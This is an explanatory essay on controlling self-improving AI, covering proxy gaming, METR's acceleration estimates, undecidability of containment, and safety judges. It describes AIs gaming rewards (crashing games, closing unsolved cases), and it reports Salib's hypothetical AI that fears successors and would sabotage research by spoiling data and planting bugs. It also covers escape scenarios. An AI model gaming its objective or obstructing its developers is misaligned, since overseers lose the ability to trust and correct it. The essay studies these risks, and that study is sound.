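# Limits of Foresight and Specification in Controlling Self-Improving AI

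## Self-improving AI and three questions about controlling it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves the means of improving itself or its successor. Each round produces a successor, which is either a modified version of the old system or a new system that the old one helped to train. Because the successor can take part in the next round, gains can compound. After enough rounds, the people who began the process may face a system that knows facts and has options they never considered.

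The idea of self-improving AI goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine: "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. How far this process goes depends on the size of each gain. If every round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, however many rounds there are. If the gains hold steady or grow, there is no such limit. Whether gains would shrink, hold steady or grow is an empirical question about AI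 research, and Good had no data on it.

### What counts as self-improvement

People now use the term for several different things. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field by a Chinese technology outlet, requires an improvement to last. A model that spends longer on a hard problem may answer it better, but this doesn't count as self-improvement because the next user gets the same model.

The oldest idea of self-improving AI is a single program that rewrites its own code, and a separate body of theorems deals with whether such a program could prove a rewrite safe before making it. A modern AI model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so the nearest equivalent is a model that edits its own weights. Huxiu describes one such experiment, called Self-Rewriting. A model with 27 billion weights improved for eight rounds in a row and gained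 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems. Smaller models either did not improve or made themselves worse.

An agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) can also improve its prompts, tools and stored notes without changing its weights. Huxiu reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6% with no change to the underlying model.

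A laboratory can also use its models to help build the next model. The loop then includes the whole company and its staff, which makes it hard to say what the "self" is. Salvaggio objects to the term for this reason. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group of specialists who had to ask whether a process counts if people still carry out some of the steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says that no such system exists yet. Partial versions already exist under the looser definition at the start of this section. Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, found that experts disagreed about what these partial versions mean. Some thought they could lead to full automation, while others saw them as a mundane extension of existing software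 tools.

### Goals, proxies and pressure

In any of these forms, somebody has to tell the system what "better" means. Much of the difficulty starts with that definition, as the example of a telephone helpline shows.

The manager of the helpline has an intended goal, which is to solve callers' problems. Nobody can visit each caller a week later to see whether the router still works, so the manager counts closed cases. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. A specification is any statement of what a worker or a system should do, such as a rule, a test, a scoring formula, or a long written document. Here, the specification is the rule that a case counts once the operator marks it closed.

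Suppose an AI system takes over the phones. In training, it handles practice calls and receives a reward of one point for every case it closes. The training objective is the quantity that training is designed to increase, here the average number of points per call. The training procedure increases it by adjusting the system's weights so that behavior that earned points becomes more likely.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for ways to raise its proxy, here the number of cases closed. Under light pressure, the system learns to skip the small talk and look up the fault sooner, so it closes more cases and solves more problems. Under heavy pressure, it searches through many more ways of closing a case and finds some that don't solve the problem, such as marking the case closed while the caller hunts for a serial number, or telling callers that the fault will clear overnight.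 The number of closed cases keeps rising while fewer problems get solved, even though the definition of the proxy hasn't changed.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a real case in which designers penalised game-playing AIs for getting killed, hoping they would learn to play well. The AIs instead found elaborate sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they lost.

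### Where self-improvement stands

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) is the most detailed account by a developer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good as the old, eight times as much code still implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

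Claude is strongest where someone else has fixed the target. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. (The multiple depends on how much slack the starting program has, so it is no guide to how much faster real training has become.)

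Evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

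In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it access and free use of their models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the findings. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public basis for this estimate is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown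 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR estimates that AI is responsible for most of this change, perhaps 80%, but stresses that the figure is uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Other factors have contributed to a speed-up before. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and the likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Readers cannot settle the question themselves because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much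 of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway.

Anthropic itself was unsure how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research but not yet doubling its pace, while in the private version it called it plausible that AI was more than doubling it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

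The twofold figure concerns benchmark scores, which can be high even when the work is poor. One entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The figure also does not show AI improving itself unaided, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

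If AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her model, capability is the product of training compute (the computation that goes into a model) and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better algorithms require both labour and computation for experiments, and if these count equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain then takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so she estimates perhaps ten times, and says that the true number could be substantially higher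 or lower. Her estimate depends on the uncertain twofold figure and on further assumptions of its own, but it shows why the same facts can lead to "two" in one article and "ten" in another.

METR published newer measurements on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth measuring is part of research, so a self-improvement loop without people would have to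 do that too.

### Why the loop might stall, or the AI might decline

Anthropic's own account includes a scenario in which progress flattens out, either because more computation and data may not produce good judgment or because chips and electricity may run short. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes a more general limit, which is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes four-fifths of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that portion took no time, the whole job could go at most five times faster. Anthropic has already met this limit, as human review became a bottleneck when there was so much more code to check. Huxiu cites a study of self-improving systems in which checking the results accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost.

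Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the curves it measures has flattened so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding on trust.

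Salib gives a stranger reason why the loop might stop. The usual assumption is that a system with almost any goal would improve itself, since more capable systems are better at reaching goals. Salib, a law professor, replies that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. (He uses "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

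An AI could copy the code for its training objective into the successor, which seems to give it an advantage over people here. Salib answers that the goal a system learns can differ from the objective that trained it. In one experiment he cites, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest.

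Suppose an AI is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to pursue bending metal into clip shapes. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to pursue casting. This makes it better at the objective, but it now competes with the first AI for metal. The first AI cannot avoid this by copying its learned goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody yet knows how to read.

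Salib argues that an AI's response to this depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and aligning a successor is the hardest, since nobody has managed it. An AI that developed in this order would see the danger before it could build the successor, and would wait. Salib therefore predicts that AIs will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

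At present they have little. Salib concedes that people may continue improving AI regardless, and he leaves out tools with no model of their own goals, which people could still use to improve AI. At Anthropic, people decide to build the next model and Claude does much of the work, so the acceleration METR measured does not test his prediction. Developers also retire old models in any case, which Salib counts as a reason for an AI to obstruct research. But this might equally lead an AI to help, if a successor it has shaped would serve its goals better than one it has not. And an AI that declined to help would hardly be under control, since the methods Salib imagines for holding back human researchers include spoiling their data and planting bugs in their code.

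### Foresight, specification and values

Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up or stalls, people will be using systems that can search through more options than people can. This raises three questions about control. Can people anticipate what such a system will discover? Can a stated goal, or a substitute such as a list of prohibitions or a disposition to accept correction, control the system when it finds options nobody listed? And if the system had all the relevant facts, including a complete record of how people behave, would those facts settle what it ought to value?

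The helpline example suggests that a good answer to one of these questions would not settle the others. A manager might foresee every trick for closing cases early and still be unable to write a rule that blocks them all while allowing honest short calls. A manager who could state exactly what counts as a solved problem would need much less foresight, because any trick that scored well would also have solved the problem. But that statement would capture only what the manager wants. Some callers ring mainly because they are lonely, and no log of calls, however complete, would show whether the helpline should hurry them off the line. Even if the company answered that question correctly, it would still have to convey the answer to the system through a reward, rule or instruction, and the system would keep searching for anything it left out.

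## How far a more capable system can be predicted

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than any of the people who wrote it. None of them could have predicted its move in every position, because anyone who could do that could have played those moves and been just as strong. A helpline manager who tried to foresee every trick a more capable system might use to close cases early would face the same limit.

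The general rule is Vinge's principle, which says that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, restricts the rule to domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer. The editor John Campbell rejected his story about an intellect greater than any human's, replying that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

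One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, which is why the rule applies only to people without a machine's help. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Working through the calculations by hand is also a slow way of running the program, and people usually want a prediction before they run it.

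### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would probably win its games. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to show how odd this knowledge is.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue. It has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. This forecast is calibrated, meaning that things you rate at 5% happen 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves gets played. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast is the same for both players on every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your probabilities for the moves therefore don't include what you know about who will win. If you could calculate all the consequences of each move, they would include it, but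 then you would also know which move Deep Blue would play.

A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which player makes it. Suppose your forecast is now more detailed and gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 1%. Deep Blue plays a move only if its search rates that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. If it gives up its queen, the sacrifice is probably much stronger than you realised, and you should expect to lose sooner. The same sacrifice by RandomBlue is probably a bad move drawn at random, so you should expect to win sooner.

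An overseer who sees an AI do something strange must judge whether the AI has made a mistake, without knowing how capable it is. If the helpline AI closes a case after three seconds, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have found a very effective way of closing cases. To tell which, the manager needs some idea of the system's capability and what goal it is pursuing.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result its actions will bring about. The confidence extends only to the result the agent pursues. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so Deep Blue's programmers knew what they would get. The helpline manager can be confident only that the number of closed cases will rise. If training has produced a goal that differs from the objective, as with the AI that collected keys it did not need, even that forecast becomes doubtful.

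People can sometimes predict an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the pipes are metal to keep their shape and that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to find the same means useful.

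### Options nobody thought of

A probability forecast over 20 chess moves starts from a complete list, but outside chess an agent may have options that nobody has listed. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. This depends on the domain. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice can be sure that the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

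Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a person can foresee every possible move and learn a good reply to it, so even a perfect opponent can only draw. But this guarantee covers only moves within the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. No real tic-tac-toe program could do this, but a more capable system might find ways to act outside its game, because every computer is part of a much larger world.

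An agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than people, because it may search among options they rarely consider. For example, some game-playing AIs learned to crash the game before they lost. These AIs were not smarter than their designers, who had never thought of crashing as a move.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is a harder case. Here the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century reader who wants to cool a house. A plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to this reader. A drawing of an air conditioner would not, because its working depends on facts about gases and liquids that nobody in the eleventh century knew. Asking an AI to submit its plans for approval doesn't solve this problem, since the reader has the whole plan on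 paper and still can't judge it. (AI systems have already found features in data that their designers did not know were there.)

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments on both sides of the question of how much of the world is like the air conditioner. On one side, human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. On the other side, people know the rules of some domains very well. Even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such knowledge can rule out particular outcomes, but it is harder to apply to a helpline, which consists mostly of people talking to each other, because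 nobody has laws of conversation as reliable as those of chemistry.

### Why no checker works for every program

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can work out, limits how far people could rely on a program to read an AI's code and report whether the AI will ever do harm.

The limit comes from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the method behind his proof to a safety checker. Suppose the checker takes the code of any program and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Someone could then write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program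 does something unsafe if the verdict is "safe" and behaves safely if the verdict is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong in both cases.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is much more general. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on a program's input-output behavior and not on how its code is written. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

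Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive a result about harm directly from the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) always answers correctly whether running program R on input D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
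3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful act.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any person), Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a system could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Containing it would then require a correct answer about every program. They conclude that the best anyone could hope for is a checker with a small but positive error rate.

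*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result about self-improvement. The function that program *e* computes is written φₑ, and *u*(φₑ) is a score for how well that function serves a fixed objective. A successor meets the objective if *u*(φₑ) ≥ θ, where θ is a pass mark, such as a score just above the current system's. If some programs reach θ and others do not, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it passes. Zhang and colleagues call this the "incompleteness of foresight". It applies to the AI as much as to its designers, since no system, however capable, has a general method for telling whether its next rewrite will be an improvement.

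Any test that always gives an answer must therefore accept some successors that are not improvements or reject some that are. A cautious option is to accept only successors that the system can prove are better, and to pass up any improvements it can't prove. The theorem covers only what a program computes, so it does not apply to a successor that gives the same answers faster.

### Proving particular programs safe

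The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues' article in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved far more complicated software correct.

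A checker can also avoid errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Its users could then run only the programs it has proved safe. Some safe programs would go unused, but no unsafe one would be run, as long as the checker's definition of safety was right.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that designers could keep to programs they can verify. They reply that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A system meant to help with epidemics or poverty, they say, needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that a system capable of running any program need not run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but in practice people carry out the ones that help with the problem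 at hand. CSER's logic is right, since nothing in the theorem prevents designers from building a highly capable system that runs only code that they or it have checked. Whether anyone can build one is an engineering question, and CSER itself warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection, that some of the properties at issue fall outside Rice's theorem. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once, so intelligence probably depends on more than input and output. Containment may too. A program could write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching would see it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not show either property to be undecidable. However,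 this does little to show that a perfect checker is possible. Fox agrees that the result follows if containment means only that a program's outputs do no harm, and suspects that the broader kind of containment is undecidable anyway. One reason is a series of five role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI and using only a chat window, three times persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out.

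Melo and colleagues describe how designers might build a system that is safe by construction. The designers start with a model that always finishes its computation and add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. Every output the system returns then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to predict what the model will do.

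The guarantee weakens once the model becomes an agent. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and if this loop never ends, there may be no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. Even then, a judge that examines one output at a time may approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

They acknowledge that writing the judge is the larger difficulty. The helpline's judge would have to determine whether a caller's problem had really been solved, and the manager has no exact definition of "solved" to give it.

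Yampolskiy points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that Rice's theorem need not rule out proofs about programs that people design for a purpose. But to prove that a self-improving system has become better, someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, no proof will show which is the better system until somebody decides how much each game matters.

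### Does unpredictability make safety impossible?

Yampolskiy (2019) goes further and argues that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

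The conclusion does not follow from the proof, even if the proof is sound. A safe system must never do certain things, and people can sometimes prove that it won't without knowing what it will do instead. Few people could say what a calculator will show when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers, but its designers can prove that it will show the right answer. Yampolskiy's argument also needs the premise that nobody can rule out harm without predicting each action. Melo and colleagues' judge is a counterexample to that premise, at least for any harm that someone can define.

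Yampolskiy concedes that people can predict a superintelligence statistically, with better accuracy than chance, and that they can aim for "safer" AI. He also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

He also quotes people who think we can predict a good deal. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence would reshape the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew what values its creators would have could roughly predict the outcome. This is Vingean uncertainty on the largest scale, and like the forecast about the helpline, it has the weakness of assuming that the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend.

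In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the impossibility results without qualification and argues that people should give up on complete control and instead manage risk by monitoring systems and correcting them when they deviate from expected behavior. Haider's definition of complete control includes fully predicting the AI's actions, which Vinge's principle alone rules out. The advice is sensible whether or not the theorems apply to real systems, because developers do not assemble today's large models from parts they have proved safe, so for now they have to rely on testing and monitoring.

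### Forecasting from trends

Developers can forecast some things about a model before they train it, the best known being pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability *p* to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, so a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Developers forecast the loss using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier training runs that relate loss to model size, data and computation. The average is fairly predictable because it covers a huge number of words, so surprises on individual words tend to cancel out.

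Particular abilities are harder to forecast than average performance. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. A modest improvement in average performance can therefore make a model good at a task it used to fail most of the time, and developers may not know in advance which tasks these will be.

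Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what a model learns. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability, and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

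Even a broad speed-up may miss particular skills. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four capability measures and found it in three. In the fourth, built from a test called WeirdML V2, progress stayed on a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Forecasting when models will reach a given loss is even harder. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found a sharp break in the trend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old trend by nine months would have predicted a drop of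 less than 0.02, but at the new rate the drop was about 0.12.

Scaling laws relate loss to resources, while the METR chart tracks progress by date, so the break in the chart does not show that scaling laws failed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks the break may have a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used idle computing power. If so, the fast rate should end when the backlog runs out. If AI is instead speeding up research, the fast rate could continue or increase. Thirteen data points, only some of them from after the break, are too few to settle which explanation is right.

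On either explanation, the old trend was a poor guide because it left out what researchers were about to discover or fix. As AI systems do more of the research, forecasts of progress will depend more on what those systems discover, which Vinge's principle suggests will be especially hard for people to predict.

Loss may still be useful as a warning signal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each developer would commit not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This requires much less foresight than a forecast, because developers only have to notice when they reach the limit. But Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give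 developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't cover.

### Which outcomes could people assess?

Trends in loss do not show what successful self-improvement would do to the world. Conitzer found little agreement about this in the working group he joined in October 2026, which listed conditions under which it would be reasonable to proceed. One proposal was to fix weaknesses in cybersecurity, and another was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels.

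At the first level, self-improvement produces a much stronger version of today's AI. It easily proves theorems and breaks into computers but stays mostly in the digital world. At the second level, AI acts directly in the physical world, running robot factories and perhaps building new ones, but still reasons in terms people can understand. At the third level, it thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way, and people watch things change without understanding what is happening.

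People have the best chance of assessing AI that stays digital, because they can check many of its results without following how it found them. Proof-checking software can confirm a proof even if the search that produced it was strange. Still, people have been poor at predicting how today's AI would fail. Conitzer doubts that researchers clearly anticipated several of the safety failures of the past two years, including the precise nature of recent hacking incidents.

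When an AI runs factories but reasons in familiar terms, people could in principle follow an honest explanation of each decision, though they might not have time or might stop trying. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for a still more capable successor.

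Conitzer compares the third level to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but this helps little in choosing a country. Even after the move, the dog will have only a limited understanding of what happened and no idea what the alternative was.

Conitzer is not convinced by some people's view that human intelligence is universal, meaning that we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. He imagines aliens with a poor intuition for Newtonian mechanics, who might correctly predict the result of any mechanical experiment put to them and still never think of the wheel. People may be in a similar position with quantum physics, able to calculate what a given device will do but not to see which devices are possible. If so, they could check an AI's proposals one at a time and still have little idea what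 it might propose next.

Anthropic's account of self-improvement describes a less extreme future, in which even a very capable AI can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. Conitzer reads this as falling short of the third level and perhaps of the second. But such delays would only slow the change, and the extra time to watch helps only if people know what to look for. An eleventh-century householder with an air conditioner would notice that the room was cool, but not that the leaking refrigerant was damaging the ozone layer, because he had never heard of ozone.

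## Variables that designers did not know about

People often miss things they have concepts for, unlike the householder, who had never heard of ozone. The remedy depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose the helpline manager is trying to foresee what the AI might do. She knows that some callers have an old router that needs a different repair, but not how many. This is a known variable with an unknown value, so she can count the routers or plan for a range. She also knows that the phone system hangs up after two minutes of silence, but assumes this has nothing to do with closing cases. If the AI learns that staying silent ends calls, and that ended calls count as closed cases, she has dismissed a variable that mattered. Some callers may also speak with a rhythm that shows they will give up if left on hold. If nobody has ever noticed this rhythm, the manager never had the chance to consider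 it, let alone dismiss it.

Dismissed and unconceived variables are both omitted variables, meaning features of the world that affect the outcome but are missing from the designers' model or specification. Widening the margin of error does not help with either, because a wider range for the number of old routers still does not cover a trick that uses silence. The manager could find a dismissed variable by reviewing everything she decided to ignore, but that would not reveal a variable she never thought of. This is why an agent that knows about an unconceived variable may be strongly uncontainable. Leaving a variable out of a goal causes further trouble once a system optimises that goal, but people can only include the variable if they know it exists.

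### Lithium-7

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers believed lithium-6 would add to the blast and lithium-7 would be inert. In the explosion, lithium-7 turned far faster than they expected into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

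The designers knew that the bomb contained lithium-7 but assumed it would have no effect. More careful work on lithium-6 would not have corrected this error. Physicists had handled another possibility better in 1946, when they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not.

After the bomb went off, physicists could explain the error in terms they already used. The explanation came too late for the people under the fallout, but it let later designers include the reaction in their calculations.

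### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Engineers usually build circuits from parts they understand and limit how those parts can affect each other. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit designed by a search without those limits. The circuit had to tell two tones apart by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells of a chip whose connections software can rearrange, but no clock or other timing component. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the tones lasted about 100,000 times longer.

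The search was a genetic algorithm, which breeds new designs from the best of the old ones. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a circuit. A computer loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how far its average output differed between the two pitches. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring of high-scoring parents, after making a few random changes to the offspring. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best one did it without visible error.

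Thompson then held cells constant to see which ones the circuit needed, and found that it used only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they should not have affected it, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, but did not establish which.

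The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to fail when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

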